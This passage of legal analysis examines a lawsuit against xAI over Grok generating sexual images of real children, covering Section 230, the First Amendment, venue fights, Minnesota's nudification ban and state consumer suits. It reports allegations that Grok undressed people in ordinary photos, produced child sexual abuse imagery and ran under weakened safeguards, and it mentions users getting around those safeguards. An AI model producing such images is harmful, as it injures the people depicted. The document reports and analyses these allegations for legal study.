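The state statute would make little difference to Doe's federal claims, because state law doesn't determine the defenses to them. Even in the March suit, the statute doesn't bar xAI's main argument, that a human being is to blame. Musk has said that Grok acts only on request, which is nearly the opposite of the defense the statute forbids.

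A jury can also divide fault between xAI and the user. In a California negligence case, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own percentage of the damages for emotional suffering. If a jury awarded $1 million for distress and put 70% of the fault on the user and 30% on xAI, xAI would owe $300,000. The victim would have to collect the rest from the user, who may be in prison or have no money.

AB 316 would matter most if a user made an innocent request, such as a new background for a family photograph, and Grok returned a sexual picture of the child. The user would not be to blame, and AB 316 would bar xAI from arguing in a negligence case that Grok had acted on its own. The family would still have to show that xAI had been careless. A claim under section 2252A would probably fail unless someone at xAI knew about the picture and kept or shared it.

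## Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects xAI

Even if Doe can show that xAI broke federal law, the company could argue that it is immune from her suit. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. The First Amendment protects speech, which may include some of what an AI model produces.

Press coverage of the August suit doesn't mention xAI raising either defense. But xAI's affiliate X Corp. has relied on Section 230 in other cases, and xAI is challenging a Minnesota law on tools that undress people in photographs on First Amendment grounds.

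### The Ninth Circuit's test for immunity

Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The Ninth Circuit divides this rule into three requirements, which Judge Forrest restated in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025). A defendant is immune only if:

- it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app
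- the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker
- the information came from another information content provider

The defendant has to prove that it qualifies for Section 230 protection. The second requirement is that the claim treats the defendant as a publisher, and judges decide this by looking at the legal duty behind the claim. A claim meets this requirement if the company could fulfill that duty only by monitoring or removing what users post.

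The third requirement matters most for Grok's pictures. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. xAI therefore can't gain immunity just by showing that a user helped create a picture. It must also show that its own part was too small, or of the wrong kind, to count as creating or developing it.

### Whether Grok contributes to what makes a picture illegal

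Taken literally, "in part" could remove immunity from almost every website, since websites format and arrange what users post. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the phrase in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), holding that a service becomes responsible for content only if it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful.

Roommates.com matched people who were looking for housemates. It made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The court held that the site wasn't immune for those questions or for the profiles it built from the answers, because the questions and profiles were themselves the alleged discrimination. The site was immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

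The court also said that an editor who corrects the spelling in a libelous message remains immune, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence denying that someone stole a painting does not, because that edit creates the libel. Using Grok to undress a child in an ordinary photograph looks much more like deleting the "not", because the user supplied a lawful picture and Grok's model added what made it illegal.

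Doe's claim over new images concerns pictures that didn't exist until Grok made them. If a user uploaded an old abuse image of her, xAI could say that the image was already illegal when Grok received it, but that is true only of the original.

xAI's better argument is that Grok is a neutral tool. The user asks for the sexual content, and the model carries out lawful and unlawful requests in the same way. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, think the same logic that protects recommendation algorithms should protect generative tools, whose output also depends on what users want. Congress even included software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" in its definition of the services that Section 230 covers.

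None of those verbs describes inventing a naked body for someone who was photographed in clothes. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated content might go beyond picking and digesting and so fall outside Section 230. His remark wasn't a ruling, but the distinction is sensible. A search engine finds a picture someone else made, whereas Grok generates the new body's appearance, usually with little detail from the user.

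Grok's instructions also make it harder to call the tool neutral. According to Hendrix, the plaintiffs in the January suit quote Grok's published instructions, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a stated policy applied. Those instructions concern adults, so they are weaker evidence in a case about children.

Some legal scholars favor a middle position. Jess Miers told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators. Under the current statute, though, a co-creator has no immunity because it is responsible "in part" for the content. Good safeguards would help xAI show that it lacked knowledge or took reasonable care, but they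 don't affect whether it helped create the picture.

### What courts have decided about AI output

The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, comes from the same federal district as Doe's case. Investors said that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

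On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. In that case, Meta had only distributed what the scammers wrote. Together, the two rulings suggest that xAI would lose its immunity by generating a picture, but X could keep it when recommending a user's post.

*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Seeborg assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and Baran and colleagues note that he could have ruled against Meta on the narrower ground that it had contributed materially to the advertisements. He went further and treated Meta as a possible creator of the advertisements. The difference could matter to Doe because a creator may be directly liable, while a plaintiff who alleges aiding must usually prove that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing it aided.

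In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on another ground. The investors' claim that Meta itself had made false statements to them was really a securities claim, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Goldman considers this a common problem in the Ninth Circuit, where the argument that defeats Section 230 often ruins the rest of the plaintiff's case. Doe largely avoids this problem because proof that xAI made the picture would help her both defeat Section 230 and prove a violation of section 2252A, although she would still need to prove knowledge.

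*Bouck* might also help her prove knowledge. Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no person had seen how suspicious they looked. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to rely on software and couldn't use that choice to claim ignorance. If the judge in San Jose agreed, a warning from one of xAI's classifiers might count against the company even if nobody read it. Goldman criticizes this part of the ruling, with some justification, because Seeborg didn't explain when a company is considered to know what its software has detected. A judge would probably want a better explanation before applying the idea to a criminal statute.

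Few other courts have ruled on the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) concludes that most early chatbot cases have depended on ordinary rules about defective products, negligence and defamation. The firm represented X in *Doe v. Twitter*, so it has no obvious reason to understate how far Section 230 extends. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes an earlier ruling on AI used for moderation, and Claims Journal (2026) reports a Delaware decision on false statements by Google's chatbot.

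| Case | Court and date | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* | Northern California, December 2024 | Moderated users' content | Section 230 applied |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Central Florida, May 2025 | Talked with a teenager | Most claims proceeded without a ruling on Section 230 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Georgia state court, May 2025 | Made false statements about a man | OpenAI won under defamation law |
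| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Northern California, March 2026 | Promoted scammers' advertisements | Section 230 applied |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Northern California, March 2026 | Wrote and illustrated advertisements | Section 230 didn't apply at that stage |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Delaware state court, July 2026 | Made false accusations about an activist | Claims proceeded under defamation law |

None of these decisions binds the judge in San Jose. One district judge doesn't have to follow another, even in the same court, and the Ninth Circuit hasn't decided whether Section 230 covers what a generative model produces. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still called this an issue of first impression.

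Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued in Florida, had not claimed Section 230 as a defense by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A commentator there took this as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work, though it is only a small clue. xAI could argue that Section 230 does cover generative AI, because Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude it, and Congress wouldn't need that bill if the law already did so. Courts give that kind of argument little weight, because legislators often propose bills just to clarify the law.

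*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified the March suit as a possible test case. If the judge in that suit rules first, Doe's lawyers will have a decision on nearly the same facts. Under existing law, Doe has the better argument for any picture that Grok generated.

### *Doe v. Twitter* and X's role as a host

X has a much stronger defense for pictures that other people post, mainly because of *Doe v. Twitter*. In that case, a trafficker posed as a classmate on Snapchat and persuaded two boys, one of them 13, to send him nude pictures. He then used the pictures to blackmail them into making more. A video of the material later appeared on Twitter, as X was then called, and the boys found out when it spread around their high school.

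One boy reported the video to Twitter and sent identification to prove he was in it. His mother reported it too. Several days later, Twitter told them it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its rules. By then the posts had more than 150,000 views. Twitter removed them nine days after the boy's first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened.

One of the 13 counts in the boys' complaint accused Twitter of possessing and distributing child pornography, relying on the same statutes as Doe, section 2252A and Masha's Law. The trial judge dismissed that count under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2023. It reasoned that the boys were in substance complaining about Twitter's failure to exclude something a third party had posted, and that deciding what to exclude is part of publishing.

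In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to reopen that question, and it ruled on the rest of the case:

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing and distributing child pornography | Barred | The court had already upheld the dismissal in 2023 |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | Barred | Twitter could avoid the benefit only by removing posts, and its own conduct wasn't trafficking |
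| Defective design: leaving reported posts up during review | Barred | Removing posts is a publisher's decision |
| Defective design: search tools that helped people find CSAM | Barred | Twitter would have to monitor how users exploited neutral tools |
| Defective design: a poor system for reporting CSAM | Survived | Twitter could improve the system without monitoring or removing posts |
| Negligence for not promptly reporting the video to NCMEC | Survived | The duty begins with actual knowledge and doesn't require removal |

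The ruling is harsh on victims because Section 230 barred the claim against Twitter for leaving the video online, even though Judge Forrest accepted that Twitter knew from its review that the video was child pornography. Goldman objects in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* that the ruling weakens Section 230. He expects every future plaintiff to complain about a website's reporting system, since a better one might always have led to faster removal.

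The boys asked the Supreme Court to review the case in petition No. 25-949. NCMEC, Senator Hawley, and Florida with 16 other states filed briefs, as did a group that included Marsh Law Firm, which now represents Doe. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp.* (2026), the justices refused the petition on 18 May 2026. The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force, though it doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. The two surviving claims can continue in the trial court.

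Section 230's effect on Doe's claims depends on who posted each picture. If a stranger posted one of her old images on X, Section 230 would probably protect X Corp. from a claim over hosting it. It would probably also protect X Corp. if a user made a new picture in the Grok app and then posted it on X himself, but it wouldn't protect xAI from a claim over making the picture.

A picture posted by Grok's own account is harder to classify. xAI can't plausibly call it another provider's post if xAI created and published it. But if Doe has also sued X Corp., it could argue that xAI is "another" information content provider and that X Corp. merely hosted its sister company's picture. Doe could answer that X Corp. helped build Grok into the platform's replies and is partly responsible for what it produces. Whether X Corp. was only a host would then depend on evidence about which company's staff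 designed and ran that feature.

Doe could also rely on the claims that survived. If X or xAI knew about CSAM of her and failed to report it to NCMEC, Section 230 wouldn't bar a negligence claim based on that failure. She doesn't seem to have pleaded such a claim, and she would have to show what additional harm the delay caused.

### Why the exception for criminal law rarely helps victims

Section 230 doesn't "impair the enforcement" of federal criminal law. In this exception, Congress specifically mentioned chapter 110 of the federal criminal code, which covers the sexual exploitation of children. Prosecutors can therefore charge a platform with a child pornography crime even if the material came from users.

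Courts have generally rejected victims' argument that they can use this exception too. The argument is that Masha's Law and section 2252A are both in chapter 110, so a person who sues under either is arguably enforcing that chapter. That is a reasonable reading of the words, but in *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal court in Texas dismissed a civil suit against Yahoo over child pornography in one of its online groups. The court understood "enforcement" of criminal law to mean prosecution by the government, and noted that Congress had titled the exception "No effect on criminal law".

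The First Circuit took the same view in *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com* (2016), a sex-trafficking case, as did the Ninth Circuit in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), a terrorism case. The Supreme Court later vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment without deciding the point.

In 2018 Congress made the victims' reading harder to defend by adding a separate exception for some civil suits over sex trafficking, which would have been unnecessary if the criminal exception already covered civil suits. It added nothing similar for Masha's Law. The Ninth Circuit reads even the trafficking exception narrowly, requiring proof that the website's own conduct was a trafficking crime. Earning advertising revenue across the whole site isn't enough. The March plaintiffs, who also sued under the trafficking statute, would face that rule if Section 230 applied to their case.

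Doe's lawyers could still ask for a ruling on the exception. The Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Doe v. Twitter* was unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, and the 2025 opinion didn't discuss the exception. But their chances look poor. They would do better to show that xAI made the pictures, because then they wouldn't need an exception.

### Training publishes nothing

Section 230 has little bearing on Doe's claim that xAI trained Grok on her old images. Other people supplied those images, but the claim concerns private copies that xAI allegedly collected and used to build a product, so it doesn't treat xAI as the publisher of the images. xAI could have avoided liability by not copying the files, without having to remove anything from the internet.

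xAI might argue that the claim would force it to monitor third-party content, since it would have to screen billions of images before training. The Ninth Circuit does treat a duty to monitor as a sign that a claim concerns publishing. But its decisions are about services that monitor what users post for others to see. A company that screens material for its own use is closer to a factory checking its supplies.

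xAI could also cite *Doe v. Twitter*, because the barred claim covered possession as well as distribution. But Twitter possessed the video only because it was hosting a user's post. If xAI copied an image from X into a training dataset, the copy would have a different purpose and would remain after X deleted the post. Those differences should defeat the defense, although no court appears to have ruled on the question.

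### Whether a model's output is speech

If a court decides that Section 230 doesn't protect xAI because Grok created the pictures, xAI might argue that creating them is speech protected by the First Amendment. That argument shouldn't succeed against Doe's main claim. Most appeals courts that have considered altered sexual images of real children have found them unprotected, and a picture doesn't gain protection just because a machine made it.

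The broader question of whether AI output is speech remains open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that its users had a right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights but said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company hadn't persuaded her that words assembled by a language model qualify. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

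Other rulings haven't settled the matter either. In *Starbuck*, Judge Meghan Adams called AI defamation a "new frontier" but let the case continue under ordinary precedents. In *Walters*, the Georgia court found that ChatGPT's warnings would keep a reasonable reader from taking its statement as fact. Judges can apply the usual limits on defamation claims without deciding whether a model, its developer or its user is speaking.

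The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), indicating that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be expressive. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI tool. The more the tool decides by itself, the harder it is to find a human message behind its decisions. xAI would have the same difficulty because Grok's developers didn't choose the content of any particular picture.

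The First Amendment could matter more to the court orders Doe wants. An order to stop Grok from producing child pornography would restrict only illegal material, but an order to disable all sexual image editing would also block lawful pictures of consenting adults. A judge would have to justify the broader order or narrow it.

The First Amendment could also help xAI against claims that don't require knowledge. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices feared that sellers would stock only the books they had time to inspect, which would keep lawful books from readers. xAI could make a similar argument against the March plaintiffs' strict liability claim. The argument would help less against Doe, because both of her federal claims require knowledge.

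xAI also has to be careful about combining its defenses. If it claims a Grok picture as its own speech, it comes close to admitting that it is an information content provider. The Third Circuit used that reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore outside Section 230. If xAI instead says that the user is the speaker, it strengthens its claim to immunity but has to rely on someone else's First Amendment rights. A defendant may argue both in the alternative, but a judge is likely to notice the conflict.

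### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

xAI has already run into that conflict in Minnesota. In May 2026 the state banned tools that "nudify" people, with only one legislator voting against. A tool nudifies someone if it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person's body that the original picture didn't show. Most earlier laws target the people who make or share such images. As Levy and Ortutay (2026) explain in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, this one targets the companies that supply the technology. They can face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue them.

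xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It says that it shares the state's aim of stopping nonconsensual nude images, but calls the law an overbroad restriction based on the content of speech. The law has no exception for people who consent, and companies can be liable without knowing what a user did. If users made 100,000 banned images, xAI told the court, the penalties could reach $50 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The company also argues that the ban could cover shirtless men and people in swimsuits.

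Minnesota's main reply is that the law regulates a tool, which isn't speech. Its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes xAI's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The state argues that any free speech rights would therefore belong to the users, and that xAI can't assert those rights because it says it forbids users to make these images. The law exempts software that requires real skill, so people can still use such software to make the same pictures.

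Minnesota also argues that its law would satisfy the First Amendment even if it did restrict speech. A content-neutral law must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that targets content faces strict scrutiny, so the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of protecting it. Minnesota says the law passes both tests because removing images after they spread comes too late, and because xAI has acknowledged that it can selectively disable Grok's editing feature.

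The state is less convincing on how much the law covers. In its memorandum, it partly confirms xAI's complaint about swimsuits by arguing that the ban properly applies when a tool alters a photograph of a fully clothed person to show him in a tight swimsuit. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the legislature ignored a 2020 decision in which Minnesota's Supreme Court explained how a law on intimate images could survive strict scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposes the final law because it thinks the text strikes the wrong balance.

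Judge Donovan Frank refused emergency relief on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September. He gave three main reasons:

- xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it didn't fear immediate harm.
- The company hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued.
- The public interest favored the state "steeply", since nobody disputed that these images do harm.

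The judge did not decide whether Minnesota's anti-nudification app law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker, also records no ruling on xAI's likelihood of success.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal continues, in an order of one sentence that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have doubted the law, or they may have thought that Frank gave too much weight to the delay. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes partly because a legislator waited 16 months to seek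 an injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. xAI had waited a much shorter time.

A federal judge threw out X Corp.'s separate claim that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's election deepfake law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In its suit over the nudification ban, xAI relies on the First Amendment alone.

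A final victory for xAI in Minnesota would do little to defeat Doe's claims. The Eighth Circuit's decisions don't bind a court in California, and section 2252A lacks the parts of the Minnesota law that look most vulnerable. The federal statute requires knowledge and covers a much narrower category of images, which excludes most swimwear pictures and all pictures of consenting adults. Doe may get more use from xAI's statements in the Minnesota case. If the company can turn off image editing selectively, it will have a harder time convincing the judge in San Jose that an order protecting her would be impractical.

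## xAI's response in court and the rulings so far

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public report of an answer, a motion or a ruling in the August suit, so it is not yet clear which of these defenses xAI will use. The docket may contain routine filings that no journalist has covered.

The delay isn't unusual. Federal rules gave Doe 90 days, until 24 November, to formally deliver the complaint to xAI, a step called service. A defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 if it agrees to waive formal service. If Doe's lawyers used most of the 90 days, xAI's first filing might not be due until mid-December, or late January with a waiver. The two sides can also agree to extend the deadline.

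The court reportedly set a first conference for 25 November, when the judge and lawyers would normally plan discovery and agree on a schedule. Nobody has reported whether it took place. Judges often postpone these conferences if the defendant hasn't responded yet.

Magistrate Judge Cousins may not keep the case. A magistrate judge can decide a civil suit only if every party consents, and a refusal, which needs no reason, sends the case to a district judge. The court could also relate the August suit to an earlier one, which usually puts both before the same judge. The March plaintiffs asked for this when they sued, according to AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp*. If the court related Doe's case to the January suit, Judge P. Casey Pitts would probably hear it. His rulings there are the best available guide to how xAI might begin its defense against Doe.

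### Pseudonyms

On 30 July, Pitts refused to withdraw the January plaintiffs' permission to use pseudonyms because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable, Kim reported.

The Ninth Circuit set the test for suing anonymously in *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile* (2000), a case brought by garment workers on Saipan who feared punishment for suing. A judge considers how severe the threatened harm is, how reasonable the fear is, and how vulnerable the plaintiff is to retaliation. The judge then weighs these against any unfairness to the defendant and the public's interest in knowing who is suing.

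Doe has a stronger argument for anonymity than most of the January plaintiffs. Offenders still trade images of her abuse, and publishing her name could help them find her. Her anonymity would do little to hinder xAI's defense, because a confidentiality order can let its lawyers learn who she is and investigate her claims.

Hearings and exhibits can reveal a plaintiff's identity even if she uses a pseudonym. Two days before the July hearing, the January plaintiffs asked Pitts to close the courtroom for any argument that would reveal someone's identity, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Doe's lawyers may need to make similar requests throughout the case. Under *Advanced Textile*, a judge can reconsider anonymity as a case develops, so xAI could raise the issue again before a trial.

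### The request for a pause

xAI also asked Pitts to pause the January suit during related federal criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. He refused both requests on 28 September, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. Press coverage gives the result but not his reasons.

Judges may pause a civil suit while a criminal case proceeds, but they don't have to. In *Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1995), the Ninth Circuit told them to consider first how much the civil case affects the defendant's right not to incriminate himself. That concern is greatest when prosecutors have charged the civil defendant with a crime. It matters little for xAI, because companies have no such right and nobody has reported a prosecution of xAI.

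A narrower rule, section 3509(k) of the federal criminal code, could cause Doe more trouble. It requires a court to pause a child's suit for personal injury while prosecutors pursue a criminal case over the same occurrence. Doe is an adult, and there is no report of anyone facing charges over the new images of her. But her proposed class includes children, and police have arrested several people accused of using Grok to make CSAM. xAI could argue that those children's claims must wait. Pitts's refusal weakens that argument but doesn't rule it out for a class with different members and claims.

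### The attempt to move the case to Texas

The other request depended on X's terms of service, which have required users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. X's headquarters are in Bastrop, in a different federal district. Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor, told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping". The federal judges in Fort Worth include Reed O'Connor, who has presided over two Musk-related suits and whose 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock.

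The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013) that judges should enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but exceptional cases and give no weight to the plaintiff's own choice of court. Plaintiffs who want to stay in California therefore usually argue that they never agreed to the clause or that it doesn't cover their dispute.

xAI argued that the three January plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of updated terms and had then kept using their accounts. It also pointed out that three judges in the same district had enforced X's clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI hadn't produced screenshots of the sign-up screens or identified who saw which one. They objected that X had revised its terms during the lawsuit. They also said that one plaintiff had joined under terms that didn't bind users to future changes.

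Pitts could have accepted one of those objections or given weight to the fourth plaintiff, who isn't alleged to use X. The difference matters for Doe because a finding that X's notices were inadequate would help any user of the platform, while a ruling based on the fourth plaintiff would help people who never dealt with X.

### The privacy ruling on Grok's terms

A ruling in another Grok case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, explains more fully when xAI's terms bind a user. The plaintiff, a Grok user, accused xAI of disclosing private information to third parties. He sued on 14 May 2026 on behalf of everyone in the United States who had entered queries on Grok's website, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. One week later, xAI asked to move the case to Texas, citing two versions of Grok's terms.

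On 13 August, a federal judge in California refused to move the case to Texas. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Eric Goldman's blog post *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* explains that both sides agreed the case should move if a contract existed. xAI lost because it couldn't show that one did.

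The sign-up screen used a sign-in wrap, a notice telling people that they accept the terms by continuing. The Ninth Circuit enforces such a notice only if a reasonable person would see it and the user then does something that clearly shows agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), it rejected a notice in tiny gray type that the page's design made easy to miss.

*Skaggs* concerned Grok's own website, so it doesn't establish that X's notices were inadequate. xAI can also redesign its screens, and people who join afterward might not be able to raise the same objection. But the plaintiff in *Skaggs* had used the product, whereas someone whose picture a stranger gave to Grok may never have seen any of these screens.

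### Why the clause may not reach Doe

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If Doe has never used X or Grok, xAI has no agreement with her to enforce. The user who made the picture may have accepted the terms, but he couldn't give up her choice of court. Doe's federal claims come from statutes that protect the person in an image, whether or not she has an account with the company she is suing.

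A person who never agreed to a contract may still have to accept its burdens if they claim its benefits, and the Ninth Circuit sometimes applies a forum clause to outsiders whose conduct is closely related to the contract. xAI might point out that Doe relies on its terms to argue that public posts on X became training data. But she cites them as evidence of what xAI did with other people's posts, not to enforce a promise xAI made to her.

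Press coverage doesn't mention whether Doe has an X account. If she does, xAI could argue that its terms cover her claims even though the claims have nothing to do with how she used the platform. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, the current terms for Grok, apply to "any disputes between you and us". *Revitch v. DIRECTV* (2020) would help her resist that reading. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that an AT&T phone customer didn't have to arbitrate with DIRECTV, which AT&T bought years after he signed his contract. If Doe joined X before it became xAI's sister company, she could make a similar argument, unless a later update to the terms bound her.

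xAI could also lose on the clause and still ask for a transfer because Texas would be more convenient for the parties and witnesses. Without a contract, though, Doe's choice of court would count in her favor, and many of the engineers who built Grok worked in California.

A similar case in New York had a different outcome. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*, the mother of one of Musk's children sued over intimate images that users had made of her with Grok. The judge ordered the case transferred to Texas. In July he refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, because she hadn't shown that she was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

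xAI also sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms by suing in New York. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying". It would be hard for xAI to do the same to Doe if she never accepted the terms.

### What a transfer would change

If the case moved to Texas, the federal court there would follow the Fifth Circuit's reading of federal law, so *Elden v. Nirvana*, the Ninth Circuit decision that helps Doe sue as an adult, would no longer be binding. Doe would gain *Mecham*, the Fifth Circuit's ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect altered sexual images of real children. She would probably lose more than she gained, because whether an adult can sue under Masha's Law is less settled than whether the Constitution protects such images.

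Grok's terms send a dispute to arbitration if the Texas clause is unenforceable "for any reason", and they ask users to give up class actions. If the terms applied and the Texas clause were unenforceable, a private arbitrator would decide Doe's individual claim, and the class would need another representative.

This fallback clause doesn't help xAI when no contract exists. A 2022 federal law also lets people who allege sexual assault or sexual harassment reject arbitration clauses and class-action waivers they accepted before the dispute. Making a sexual image of someone may not meet the law's definitions, which Congress wrote without image generators in mind.

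The terms could still matter for the rest of the class. Some members will have X accounts, and they may have accepted different versions of the terms on different screens. xAI could argue that these differences are another individual question that makes a class action unmanageable. The court could respond by separating users from non-users, and minors could argue that California law generally lets them cancel their contracts.

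### The March suit and xAI's defense in London

The court does not appear to have ruled on a motion to dismiss the March suit. The plaintiffs expanded the suit in July, which probably contributed to the delay. An amended complaint replaces the original, so defendants usually have to refile any motion to dismiss the original, and Stability AI also needed time to respond.

A ruling in that suit could be the first on whether Masha's Law and section 2252A apply to a company whose model altered a photograph. But the judge might postpone the hardest federal questions, because the case could continue on the negligence and design claims alone.

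xAI has given a fuller answer to a claim in Britain. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing over sexualized images of her that users made with Grok. The company denies her claims and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

That argument would be weak against Doe. The federal definition includes altered pictures of identifiable minors, so xAI couldn't defend itself by showing that the scene never happened. The word "obviously" would also be hard to justify for realistic pictures, especially if someone made them from records of real abuse.

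### The state lawsuits

States have also sued, and their cases differ from Doe's in their legal basis and in what they could achieve. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia became the first states to sue over Grok's sexualized images, and New Mexico followed on 1 December. All three suits rely on consumer-protection laws.

| | Oregon | Virginia | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court | A Virginia state court | First Judicial District Court, Santa Fe County |
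| Main statute | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Unfair Practices Act |
| Defendants | xAI's two companies, X Corp. and SpaceX | xAI, X and SpaceX | xAI, X Corp., SpaceX and Musk |
| Money sought | Damages, penalties and profits from the tool | Damages, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | Profits, and penalties of $5,000 per willful violation |

xAI appears in the Oregon case under a newer name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, which it adopted in October. Silverman reports that Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks, and acting in "unconscionable" ways. In the state's own announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (Duncan, 2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield objects that the companies promoted both Grok and X as safe.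 The state wants them to give up the profits they made from the tool, according to Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*.

Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones makes a similar case, alleging that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Jones also objects to xAI's decision in January to limit image generation to subscribers, which he says let the company profit from the images without stopping them. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) describes the alleged victims of the deception as millions of Virginians, far more people than appear in the images.

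New Mexico's 83-page complaint goes further by naming Musk personally. Vikram (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, reports that the state attributes dozens of sexualized images of its residents, including children, to Grok. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, also lists SpaceX as a defendant.

The state's allegation most useful to Doe is that employees, testers and users repeatedly told the defendants that Grok was prone to generating CSAM (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). The state's announcement doesn't date those warnings. If employees gave them before the surge of images in January, they could help Doe show that xAI deliberately avoided learning what Grok was producing, though they would still concern Grok in general rather than a picture of her.

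### How a state's case differs from a victim's

A consumer-protection case usually alleges that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly. Oregon can build much of its case on the difference between what the companies told users about safety and what they knew. It doesn't need class certification or proof that a particular victim appears in a particular picture. Doe, by contrast, has to prove that xAI committed a crime involving an image of her and that the crime injured her.

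The states may also find it easier to prove the companies' state of mind. Under Oregon's statute, a violation is willful if the company knew or *should have known* that its conduct was a violation. Evidence that xAI was merely careless could therefore support a penalty in Oregon without being enough to support a claim by Doe.

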